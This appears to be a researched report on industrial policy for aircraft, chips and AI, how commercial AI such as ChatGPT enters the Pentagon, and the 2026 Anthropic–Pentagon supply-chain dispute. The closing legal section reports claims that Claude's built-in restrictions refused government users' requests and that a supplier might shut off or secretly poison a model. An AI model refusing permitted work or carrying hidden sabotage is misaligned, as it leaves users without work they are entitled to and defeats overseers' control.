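Baldwin and Krugman applied the theory to the wide-bodied Airbus A300, whose closest competitor was Boeing's 767. Four European governments backed Airbus with loans that it had to repay only if it made a profit. The two economists simulated sales of both aircraft up to 1998. They chose the model's settings to match the 1984 price ($50 million), total sales (48 aircraft) and Airbus's market share (about 40%). Then they ran the model again without Airbus. The table shows the difference Airbus made, in billions of 1974 dollars, with future gains and losses discounted at 5% a year.

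| | Gain to buyers of aircraft and air travel | Cost to producers or taxpayers | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1.43 | 1.47 (subsidy) | −0.04 |
| United States | 2.30 | 5.28 (Boeing's lost profit) | −2.98 |
| Rest of the world | 1.81 | 0 | 1.81 |

Europe subsidized Airbus but did not capture Boeing's excess profits. The subsidy did not keep Boeing out of the market, and the Airbus A300 lost money. Much of Boeing's lost profit went to airlines and their passengers, because without Airbus a 767 would have cost about $69 million in 1984 instead of $50 million. Europe came close to breaking even only because many of those airlines and passengers were European.

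Whether Europe gains depends on the assumptions. It gains about $0.6 billion at a discount rate of 3% but loses about $0.9 billion at 10%. The result also switches between a gain and a loss depending on how strongly airlines respond to price, which Baldwin and Krugman partly guessed. The United States loses under every assumption they tried. In a comment published with the study, the economist Richard Harris objected that they had inferred the size of the subsidy from their model instead of measuring it. He also thought they were wrong to ignore knowledge that spreads between firms.

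The better argument for the subsidy is that the simulation covers only one aircraft. Airbus later built the very successful A320, and it delivered more airliners than Boeing every year from 2019 to 2025. It may have needed the A300 to enter the market. But a full account would also have to include the public money spent on later aircraft and a transatlantic dispute at the World Trade Organization that lasted 17 years before a truce in 2021.

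### Do subsidies build industries?

Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, explain that subsidized industries can perform worse than others even when a government chooses its subsidies well. Early studies tended to find that industries with more subsidies or protection did perform worse, and many economists concluded that such policies don't work. But a government that wants growth will give the largest subsidies to the industries where markets work worst. Those industries will still lag, because subsidies are costly and it isn't worth spending enough to remove the whole problem. The statistics look the same when a government gives large subsidies to its friends' firms even if those firms are bad.

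Newer studies examine policies or protection that arose for reasons unrelated to the industries they affected, and their results are generally more favourable to industrial policy. For example, the Napoleonic blockade of 1806 to 1813 shielded some French regions from British competition more than others. The best-protected regions expanded mechanised cotton spinning, and the industry stayed there after the blockade ended.

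Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, studied a deliberate policy, South Korea's heavy and chemical industry drive of 1973 to 1979. The government feared that American troops would leave and wanted industries that could support arms production, so it steered cheap loans to steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. Foreign lenders were sceptical, and the World Bank had earlier concluded that Korea had no comparative advantage in steel.

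Lane compared how the targeted industries and other Korean manufacturing changed over the same years. Relative to the others, the targeted industries' output grew by more than 100%, and their labour productivity was more than 15% higher. Industries that bought heavily from them also grew faster. Many of the gains persisted after the drive ended, and exporters' gains were largest in the 1980s. But Lane did not measure what the policy cost, or whether it left the economy as a whole better off.

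China's shipbuilding programme shows why those omissions matter. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) used firm-level data from 1998 to 2014 to estimate the programme's effects. China's investment and share of the world market rose dramatically, but returns were low. By subsidising additional Chinese firms, the equivalent of third entrants in the aircraft example, the policy split the industry among too many firms, left capacity idle and pushed down the world price of ships.

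Even the amount governments spend on supporting their semiconductor industries is hard to establish. Goldberg and colleagues combined historical records, a database of government measures, and a model that treats unexplained low costs in a country as a sign of subsidy. They found that, relative to the size of its market, China's support was comparable to other countries', although the database misses much of that support. They have not yet used the model to calculate whether any country's subsidies were worth their cost.

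There is reasonable evidence that a capable government can build an industry, but much less evidence that the industry will earn the country more than it cost. Juhász and colleagues similarly distinguish between policies that change what an economy produces and policies that make it better off. They also argue that governments don't need to pick winners consistently, provided they are willing to stop supporting the losers. Their example is two American loan guarantees, one to the solar company Solyndra, which failed, and a similar one that helped Tesla survive. Tesla repaid its loan in 2013, but its shareholders received nearly all of the later rise in its value, while taxpayers bore the loss on Solyndra.

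### How profit becomes national income

A firm's profit benefits its home country only to the extent that people there, or their government, receive it. Suppose a frontier firm makes $5 billion of profit on its foreign sales. The government taxes this at 20% and collects $1 billion. Domestic shareholders own 60% of the firm, so they get $2.4 billion of the remaining $4 billion. The country's gain is $3.4 billion, or 68% of the profit, and foreign shareholders get the other $1.6 billion.

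A country also gains if the firm pays its staff more than they could earn elsewhere. Only the excess counts, because the staff would have earned the rest in another job. Spencer and Brander point out that a country can gain in this way even from a foreign-owned firm.

Governments can collect rents directly through tax, but firms can often move their profits to places with lower rates. Ireland collects billions of euros a year in tax from American companies. The United States taxes some of its companies' income from foreign customers at about 14% instead of the usual 21%, partly to keep such profits at home.

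A public equity stake entitles the government to a share of the profits. If it owned 10% of the firm in the example, it would be entitled to $400 million of the $4 billion. But if all the existing owners had given up shares in proportion to their holdings, $240 million of that would otherwise have gone to domestic shareholders, so the country as a whole would gain only $160 million. If the government had bought the shares at the market price, it would already have paid for the profits that investors expected, and it would capture extra rent only if the firm did better than that. A stake is therefore mainly a way to share the rent more widely within the country, which may still be a good reason to hold one.

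### Rents compared with wider use

The gains from using a technology can be much larger than the rents from selling it. The rough formula given earlier yields a productivity gain of 1.5%, which is worth $45 billion a year in a $3 trillion economy. That is about 13 times the $3.4 billion the country gets from its frontier firm. To match the productivity gain, the country's firms would have to earn about $66 billion of foreign profit every year.

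A small economy with a very large firm can be an exception. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, earned about $36 billion after tax in 2024, more than 4% of Taiwan's GDP. Taiwan's government established the company in 1987 and still held about 6% of it in 2025, but foreigners own most of the shares.

The totals also don't show where a government should spend an additional billion dollars. A subsidy for adoption adds little to the $45 billion if businesses would adopt AI anyway, whereas a well-timed subsidy to a frontier firm might, in principle, secure the whole $3.4 billion.

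The two goals conflict over price, because sellers of the technology gain from scarcity while users gain from low prices and many competing suppliers. Suppose the firm sells $10 billion of AI abroad and $20 billion at home, then raises its prices by 10% without losing any customers at first. Its profit rises by $3 billion, and the country keeps 68% of that, or $2.04 billion. But customers at home pay $2 billion more, so the country gains only $40 million. It would lose overall if even a few businesses stopped using AI because of the higher price. A country whose firm sold mostly to foreigners would gain more from high prices.

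### What governments are doing now

According to Goldberg and colleagues, the governments of China, the United States, Japan, South Korea and India have sharply increased their financial support for chipmaking since 2020. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 offered tens of billions of dollars in grants and loans, along with tax credits for new factories. In 2025 Congress raised the main tax credit from 25% to 35% of the investment. NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* notes that similar programmes elsewhere have raised fears of a subsidy race.

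The Trump administration has also taken shares in companies. In August 2025 it acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money that earlier programmes had awarded to the company. It paid less than the market price, and the shares rose well above that price by the end of the year. Supporters say that taxpayers who finance a company should share in its success. Critics worry that the government will favour Intel in its regulation and purchasing. Intel warned investors that the stake could harm its sales abroad.

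Intel was an odd choice for a government trying to capture a frontier firm's rents, because it had fallen behind TSMC and lost almost $19 billion in 2024. Spencer and Brander warn that governments may be drawn to unprofitable "sunset industries". A stronger argument for the government's stake in Intel is security of supply, which Juhász and colleagues count as an externality. The same argument applies to the Pentagon's stake in a Californian rare-earth mine, which, according to Phenomenal World, came with a ten-year agreement to buy the mine's output.

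Washington is also promoting exports of what it calls the American AI technology stack, meaning chips, data storage and models sold together. An executive order of July 2025 offered federal financing for such packages. Lisa Su, who runs the chip company AMD, sees an opportunity to spread American technology around the world. Phenomenal World calls the plan predatory, arguing that poorer countries will lease access to AI platforms instead of gaining the knowledge to build their own, and will then find it expensive to switch. Defenders and critics both expect buyers to become dependent on American suppliers, which would be the source of the rents, but they disagree about whether buyers would get enough in return.

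Buyers can also react before they become dependent. In 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim of selling Nvidia chips to China was to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials responded by directing developers away from those chips and towards domestic ones.

Governments have taxed AI profits mainly through ordinary corporate tax, though the American government has also demanded a share of some chip sales to China. Corporate tax raises little from a firm that is still making losses. Some countries tax the revenue of digital companies instead. Britain, for example, takes 2% of what large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. Canada dropped a similar tax in June 2025 after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it.

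Companies could also share their profits voluntarily. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford suggested a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of world output. A firm gives up little by promising this while such profits are unlikely, but it would have strong reasons to get out of the promise if it earned them. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the non-profit received about 26% of the company. The non-profit can spend its money anywhere in the world, so neither arrangement would reserve the profits for the United States.

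## How does commercial technology reach the armed forces?

Some technologies have military value because they give an armed force an ability it never had. Radio, for example, let admirals direct ships beyond the horizon. More often, a technology improves something the force already does, such as aiming guns, repairing trucks or paying soldiers, though these improvements attract less notice.

A technology can also favour attackers or defenders. According to *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), electric searchlights mainly helped defenders because they let gunners in a fort see an enemy approaching at night. A government that only wants to be safe should welcome such a technology even if its rivals get it too. If a technology favours attackers, both sides may be less secure once both have it.

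### From spin-off to spin-on

During the Cold War the US military paid for much of the most advanced research, and civilian industry found other uses for the results. The internet grew out of a Pentagon network, and satellite navigation began as a military system. Defence writers call this "spin-off". The reverse is "spin-on", in which armed forces adopt technology that companies developed for ordinary customers.

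Spin-on, the military's adoption of commercial technology, became more important mainly because companies came to spend so much on research. In 1960, American military research made up a third of all research spending in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but by 1990 its share had fallen to a seventh. Within the United States, companies' research spending had overtaken the government's by 1980. By the early 2010s, the five largest American defence contractors together spent less than half as much on research as a single company such as Microsoft or Google.

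This also weakened the Pentagon's position as a customer. In 2016 the most innovative American companies got less than 2% of their sales from the Pentagon. To win its business, a company might have to set up a special accounting system, negotiate for a year or more and argue over who would own its inventions. Many companies didn't think the business was worth the trouble.

Some technologies, such as torpedoes, still have to come from military research because they have no civilian market. But a defence ministry that wants good software, chips or AI now has to deal with companies that don't need its business.

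### ChatGPT's route into the Pentagon

OpenAI's ChatGPT has travelled further along this route than most products, and its progress is unusually well documented.

Officials first have to find a product, which was easy in this case because it was famous. The Pentagon finds less famous products through scouts such as the Defense Innovation Unit in Silicon Valley, which publishes a problem and invites companies to offer solutions. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads on AI and has described its approach as "commercial-first" (CDAO, 2025).

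The next step is a prototype contract. In June 2025 the office made an agreement with OpenAI to develop prototypes for office work and warfighting. It used an "other transaction", a kind of contract that Congress exempted from most purchasing rules to attract companies unwilling to follow them. If a prototype succeeds, officials can often award a production contract without another competition. The announced value of $200 million was a ceiling, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon had legally committed just under $2 million of it. The Pentagon could choose whether to spend the rest.

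The product then needs security approval. Soldiers may not type sensitive information into the public version of ChatGPT. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for offering commercial AI tools to its staff (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that engineers have to build a separate environment, find computing power for it, track what each user may see, and gather the data the model will use. While one agency builds the environment, the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out.

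An OpenAI official expected the work to finish in early July, but "ChatGPT Mil" went live on 31 August, nearly seven months after the announcement. It is cleared for Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

Commercial technology needs separate approval to run on classified networks. In May 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, agreed with OpenAI and seven other companies to put their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, according to the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) reports that officials did not give the contract values, the timetable or which models would come first. An agreement to allow a model onto a network doesn't show that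 any intelligence analyst uses the model.

The armed forces also need trials with real users to find out whether a product helps people do their jobs, because a security test can't measure that. Those users need training first. In July 2026, for example, an air force captain was teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build AI agents. Collins (2026) reports in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* that a special task force has been fitting GenAI.mil into the daily work of the 82nd Airborne Division.

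Doctrine, the official guidance on how forces operate, usually changes later still. ChatGPT Mil has created little need to change it, because the Pentagon intends the product for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Officials on both sides told Nextgov that they did not want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat.

The last step is securing a lasting budget. HigherGov's contract record *HQ08832590012* shows that by the end of March 2026 the Pentagon had committed only $2.0 million under its prototype agreement with OpenAI. It had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. OpenAI may well earn more from the Pentagon through other contracts. But after nine months the Pentagon had committed only 1% of this agreement's advertised value, so announced ceilings are a poor guide to spending.

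### Where projects stall

Projects often fail between the prototype and lasting funding, a gap that American officials call the "valley of death". An innovation office can pay for a prototype out of research money. Buying the product in quantity usually requires money from the army, navy or air force, which plan their budgets about two years ahead. A start-up with $15 million in the bank that spends $1 million a month would run out of money nine months before a two-year wait ended.

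The new product also has to displace an existing programme. The officers who run that programme, the contractors who profit from it and the members of Congress whose voters build it all have reasons to support it, while a successful prototype may have only the people who tried it as supporters.

ChatGPT largely avoided this problem because OpenAI did not depend on the Pentagon's money and could afford to charge very little. In August 2025 GSA (2025), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, announced that agencies could have ChatGPT for $1 each. At that price, agencies did not have to cut other spending to buy it. But by September 2026 such introductory offers were expiring, and GSA had negotiated a discounted price based on how much an agency uses. GSA credits its AI deals with about $1.4 billion in savings and says they expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal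 employees. That is about $400 per employee, a rough guide to what agencies might have to find in their budgets without the discounts.

### How much does the Pentagon use AI?

The agreement with OpenAI was one of four. Anthropic, Google and xAI received similar ones in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, to develop AI agents for military and office tasks. GenAI.mil launched on 9 December with Google's Gemini as its only model, and added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026.

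Use of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, grew quickly. It had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million in June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). In September, more than two million people used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), about two-thirds of the three million soldiers, civilians and contractors who are meant to have access. The figures are not strictly comparable, since Constantin counts daily users, Graham counts weekly users, and an official release in February counted everyone who had ever used the platform, but they all point to wide adoption within a year.

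Counts of weekly users are weak evidence of military value. Pentagon officials have boasted of using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*), and an OpenAI source suggested it for travel forms. Such work takes up a lot of time in any large organisation, so the savings could be considerable. But weekly counts include everyone who asked one question, and light users of AI gained nothing at the software company studied by He and colleagues.

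Budgets also don't show clearly how much the armed forces spend on AI. WinBuzzer reports that the Pentagon sought $33.7 billion for science, technology and autonomous systems in 2026, or 3.5% of a request of $961.6 billion, but that category includes much besides AI. A narrower line in the same request, for $13.4 billion in autonomous systems, was mostly for uncrewed aircraft. Spending on chatbots and agents is scattered across software contracts and is probably small by comparison.

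### Buying or building

An armed force could instead build its own AI. The US Air Force tried this on a modest scale with NIPRGPT, a chatbot that its research laboratory launched in 2024. The Air Force retired the chatbot at the end of 2025, just after GenAI.mil launched.

Cost is the strongest argument for buying commercial technology instead of developing it. Suppose a frontier model costs $3 billion to develop and is out of date after a year. An armed force with three million users that developed its own would spend $1,000 a year per user, plus the cost of the computing power to run it. A company with 300 million paying customers could recover the $3 billion by charging each $10.

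Buying is also faster than building a model in-house, though by less than it seems. The armed force gets a finished model immediately but may wait months for security approval, which an in-house model would also need. The public version continues to improve during that wait.

Armed forces have more control over an AI model if they build it themselves, and can inspect it, train it on secret data and decide when to change it. If they buy one, the supplier can raise its price, withdraw it or attach conditions to its use. The Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic over such conditions, and in September 2026 it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other companies' models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

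The Pentagon keeps several suppliers to avoid depending on one, and an official told Vincent that it wants to prevent "AI vendor lock". This protects it against losing any one supplier, but helps less if they all want the same conditions or rely on the same chip factories in Taiwan.

A government can rent an AI model but own the data, the secure network and the tests that measure how well each model does military work. If the supplier owned these, changing supplier would be expensive. The government also needs engineers on its staff who can judge whether a product is as good as the seller claims, even if they never train a frontier model.

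### The lesson of electricity

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe study electricity to learn how a general-purpose technology affects armed forces over the long run. They conclude that electricity's effects were broad, slow and partly indirect. Most research on military innovation instead concerns particular weapons, such as aircraft carriers or nuclear bombs.

By the First World War, electricity lit harbours, fired naval guns, drove submarines under water and carried orders by telegraph, telephone and radio. Many of these uses were minor on their own, but people at the time tended to expect one decisive weapon. In 1911 a magazine imagined that the armies of 1950 would fight with waves of electricity that consumed everything for hundreds of miles. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer with more than 130 inventions, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever",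 but in the next war British radio intelligence tracked German submarines around the Atlantic.

Radio took decades to spread through the armed forces. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, partly because captains had always made their own decisions at sea and radio would let people on land give them orders.

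Electricity also strengthened armed forces indirectly, through factories. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War broke out and was making 30,000 a year by the end. War spending was the obvious cause, but Ding and Dafoe argue that cheap electric power made production on that scale possible.

Ding and Dafoe infer that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces with a strong civilian industry behind them. They support this by comparing Britain with Russia. The Russian military worked hard to electrify, training scientists, testing equipment and buying more electrical technology than anyone else in the country. Japan sent a delegation to study Russia's electric mines in 1877, and the Russians jammed Japanese naval radio in 1904. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and too few engineers, and it imported critical parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of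 its two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans learned that army's marching orders from its radio messages, and they took about 100,000 Russian prisoners in the battle.

Russia was poorer than Britain in most respects, so its weak electrical industry might not explain its failure with telephones. To check this, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which had few civilian uses. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes were as good as foreign ones. Ding and Dafoe reason that if poverty or officers' resistance to change had caused the failure with telephones, Russia should have fallen equally far behind in submarines.

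The comparison between Russia's submarines and electricity is clever but inconclusive, because a poor country can gather enough specialists for 18 submarines and still be unable to afford telephones for an army of millions. The contrast is also imperfect, since submarines ran on electric motors and Russia depended on Germany for some of their engines.

Michael Horowitz, by contrast, has suggested that if civilian and military AI remain similar, advances could spread quickly among armed forces and narrow the gap between strong and weak ones. Ding and Dafoe reply that an army must use a technology widely to be transformed by it, so an army with one dynamo has not been electrified. By the same standard, GenAI.mil has given American soldiers access to AI but has not yet transformed what they do.

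In 2021, Ding and Dafoe calculated that if AI followed a timetable like electricity's, starting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, the process would last until around the 2050s. They acknowledged that newer technologies may spread faster. Their date now looks too late because AI agents can do some of the work that slowed the adoption of earlier technologies, such as rewriting old software to fit a new system. But agents can't do much about resistance from officers who feel they are losing authority.

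### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a difficult case for a theory of slow change. In 2022 Ukrainian soldiers were using shop-bought camera drones, many made by the Chinese company DJI, to direct artillery fire. By 2024 Ukraine was making more than a million drones a year. Many were based on racing drones, with a pilot wearing video goggles steering them straight into the target. That year Ukraine also created a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems. When jamming cut the radio links, both sides began to use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable.

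Nearly every step in the Pentagon's procurement path happened faster. Soldiers tested products in battle and told the manufacturers directly what had failed. Units also raised money to buy products themselves. Doctrine changed because troops who moved in the open near the front were likely to be killed. This change has on the whole helped defenders. A government at peace cannot easily reproduce the pressure of war.

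Ding and Dafoe could answer that a drone is a narrow technology, like a submarine. The first modern submarine entered American service in 1900, and every leading navy had a substantial fleet by 1913. Drones also relied on batteries, cameras and chips that phone makers had spent years making cheap. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because its defenders can call any technology narrow if it spreads quickly and general if it spreads slowly.

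Ukraine's experience fits the claim about industry less well. It had no large drone industry in 2022, and it built one with parts that came largely from China, which also supplied Russia. A country can evidently build much of its military capability on another country's industry. The danger is that the supply may stop, as it did in 1914 when the war cut off Russia's imports of electrical equipment. China has already restricted exports of some drone parts.

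### China's procurement records

The Chinese government has made spin-on a national strategy. Its policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages the People's Liberation Army and state-owned arms makers to work more closely with civilian companies and universities. Foreign critics sometimes exaggerate the policy's reach by implying that the army can use any Chinese laboratory it wants.

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, studied 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found that China's traditional defence companies still led the market, but newer vendors and research institutions also mattered. The newer vendors won 764 contracts, according to Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US*. If each notice stands for one contract, that is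 about 27% of the sample. State conglomerates still dominated by contract value.

China's military-civil fusion policy has brought in new suppliers without displacing the old ones. This makes China's system more like America's than the policy's name suggests, although the American military now buys its most advanced AI directly from frontier firms.

Published notices probably leave out the most secret work, and a contract doesn't prove that the product works. The records also don't show clearly how fast Chinese purchases are growing. An earlier study by CSET, the Georgetown University centre where McFaul and his co-authors work, found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, but it counted only equipment.

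CSET researchers examined thousands of the Chinese army's requests to suppliers. Some were for drone swarms, deepfake tools and autonomous decision-making systems, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. These requests are better evidence of what the army wants than of what it has.

### France buys at home

European governments have another worry, because most of the frontier AI they could buy is American. France has responded by both building its own capacity and buying from a French company. In 2024 it set up a defence AI agency, AMIAD, with a planned budget of about €300 million a year and a classified supercomputer. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement that gives all its services access to models from Mistral, the leading French AI company, run on French infrastructure.

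France therefore has a supplier that the US government cannot simply order to stop selling. The drawback is that Mistral's models have generally been weaker than the best American ones. France is also not fully independent, because it bought the supercomputer from a partnership between the French telecoms company Orange and the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

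## Can a company limit how the military uses its technology?

Buying from Mistral protects France from a foreign government, but Mistral itself could still refuse military work or attach conditions to it. The Pentagon has had two well-known disputes of this kind, with Google in 2018 and with Anthropic in 2026. It let Google withdraw quietly but tried to exclude Anthropic from the defence market.

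### Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon had far more drone video than its analysts could watch, so it set up Project Maven to develop software that would pick out vehicles, buildings and people. Google supplied machine-learning software and engineers to help train the system. The company stressed that people would review whatever the system flagged, and that the work was not for offensive use.

Many of Google's employees learned of the contract from the press in March 2018. Within weeks, more than 3,000 had signed a letter asking the company to pull out and to promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, but leaked emails showed that her colleagues hoped it would grow to as much as $250 million a year. In June she announced that Google would not renew the contract when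 it ended in 2019. Google then published principles that ruled out work on weapons, though not all work for the armed forces.

Palantir, a data-analysis company that had long sought military contracts, took over much of the work. By 2025 its main Maven contract had a ceiling of about $1.3 billion. In February 2025, Google withdrew its pledge on weapons.

Google's employees had leverage because good AI engineers were scarce and could easily find other jobs. They got Google out of Project Maven, but the project continued because plenty of other companies could train software to recognise a truck. Far fewer companies can build a frontier model, so the Pentagon had more to lose when it fell out with Anthropic.

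### Anthropic's two exclusions

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the history of the later dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic one of the four agreements for AI prototypes it made that summer.

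Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its public ones. By January 2026, for example, they allowed offensive cyber operations. But they had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms, though, and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

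In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, so a promise to obey the law would do little to limit it.

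Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from federal work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and essential.

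Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, over an hour before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

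### The effect on contractors

Read literally, Hegseth's announcement would have made an aircraft manufacturer choose between its Pentagon contracts and using Claude in its payroll department. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this. A narrower memorandum of 5 March gave the Pentagon 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and required officials to add the ban to contracts with defence suppliers.

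Over a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the orders. One partner replaced Claude with a rival model for a non-military contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the orders would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and cut its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic was an interested party, and nobody could check its forecast because Lin suspended the orders on 26 March.

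### Two laws, two courts

The Pentagon relied on two laws. Section 3252, which dates from a defence act for 2011, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers a wider range of information technology. Anthropic could challenge the use of Section 3252 in a federal trial court, and chose the one in San Francisco. According to Lawfare, it had to challenge the use of the 2018 Act in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

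The two laws also define a supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "manipulate" one, so it is easier to apply to a supplier that means no harm.

On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every point. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in Section 3252, because Congress had written that definition for covert sabotage, not for a company that openly insists on its contract terms.

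The government's reasons changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off in the middle of an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government did not rebut this. Instead it argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a later version. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. She thought the emails about a deal were further evidence that officials didn't really regard Anthropic as a saboteur.

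Her ruling did not end the exclusion. A week later, Michael insisted that the designation still stood, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The case before her did not cover the designation under the 2018 Act.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority relied partly on restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and make an operation fail, according to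 Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She disagreed with the majority about the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk and thought that Anthropic did not meet it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

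Some of the conflict between the rulings comes from what each court was judging.

| Question | Lin, under Section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, under the 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No | Yes |

Both courts could be right about the definition, since the laws use different words. Their answers on speech and notice, which are constitutional questions, are harder to reconcile. But Lin was also judging the public orders by Trump and Hegseth, which were full of insults about the company's politics, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing the formal exclusion.

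Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the law even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

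### Who should decide?

The Pentagon's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how the armed forces fight, within the law.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of that decision for itself.
3. Soldiers must be able to rely on their tools, and cannot fully trust an opaque AI model whose maker objects to the mission.
4. The military may therefore exclude that supplier, from its contractors' work as well as its own.

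Anthropic's argument starts from the contract:

1. A company may choose what it sells and on what terms, and a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere.
2. The maker of a new technology often knows its limits better than the buyer does.
3. "Lawful" is too weak a limit where the law has not caught up with the technology.
4. The government may not punish a company for explaining this in public.

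The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude whenever it liked. Even the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the institute objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

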